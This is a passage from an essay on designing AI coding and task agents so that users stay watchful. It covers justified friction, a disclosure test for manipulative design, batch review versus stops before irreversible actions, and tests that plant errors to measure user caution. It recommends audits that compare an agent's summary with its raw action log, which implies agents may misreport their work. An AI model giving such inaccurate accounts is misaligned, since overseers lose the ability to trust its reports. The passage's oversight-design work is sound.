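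The reply is sound, but it justifies only some of the changes a developer might want to make, such as removing an undeserved check mark. It doesn't justify forcing an expert to wait 30 seconds before running a familiar command. It also depends on the developer knowing how reliable the agent is at the task. Compulsory friction is easier to defend when other people would bear the harm, which is also an ordinary justification for speed limits. If only the user's own files are at risk and a backup exists, the user should be able to turn the friction off. Mitchell and colleagues include a milder option that lets users decide whether and when to see the AI's output.

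One way to detect manipulation is to ask whether a design would still work if the developer explained it on the screen. A pause before a payment passes this test, because the developer can tell users that the payment can't be reversed and that they should check the recipient. A fake progress message fails the test, while planted errors pass if users know in advance that some errors are tests, even though they don't know which ones.

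### What to copy and how to test it

These arguments are reasons to start with protection that works when the user isn't paying attention, such as backups, sandboxes and limits on what the agent may do without approval. The developer can then remove unearned reassurance at little risk, because the protection will remain if users' extra caution fades.

Friction should depend on whether an action is reversible. For reversible work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit and then show the user all the changes together, with automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment. A batch review comes too late for an irreversible action, so before the agent sends a message or deletes something that has no backup, it should stop, describe the consequence and offer a safer alternative if there is one.

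Long sessions will still tire people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and audits that compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. These measures still work when the user's judgment is poor, so they come closer to protection than another on-screen question would.

Developers should test any of these designs with the people least able to check an agent's work, such as blind people using screen readers, beginners, and experts working slightly outside their field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer using an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. An average over all users could hide a failure in any of these groups, just as an accident count can hide a street's failure for blind pedestrians.

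Such a test can be small. Suppose careful users catch 60 percent of planted errors and careless users catch 20 percent. If a developer planted ten errors for each person and counted anyone who caught at least four as careful, the test would misclassify about 5 percent of careful users and 12 percent of careless ones. Repeating it after several months would show whether the caution had lasted. The developer would also have to count the people who turned the feature off or stopped using the agent, since those who remain may be the people who found checking easiest.
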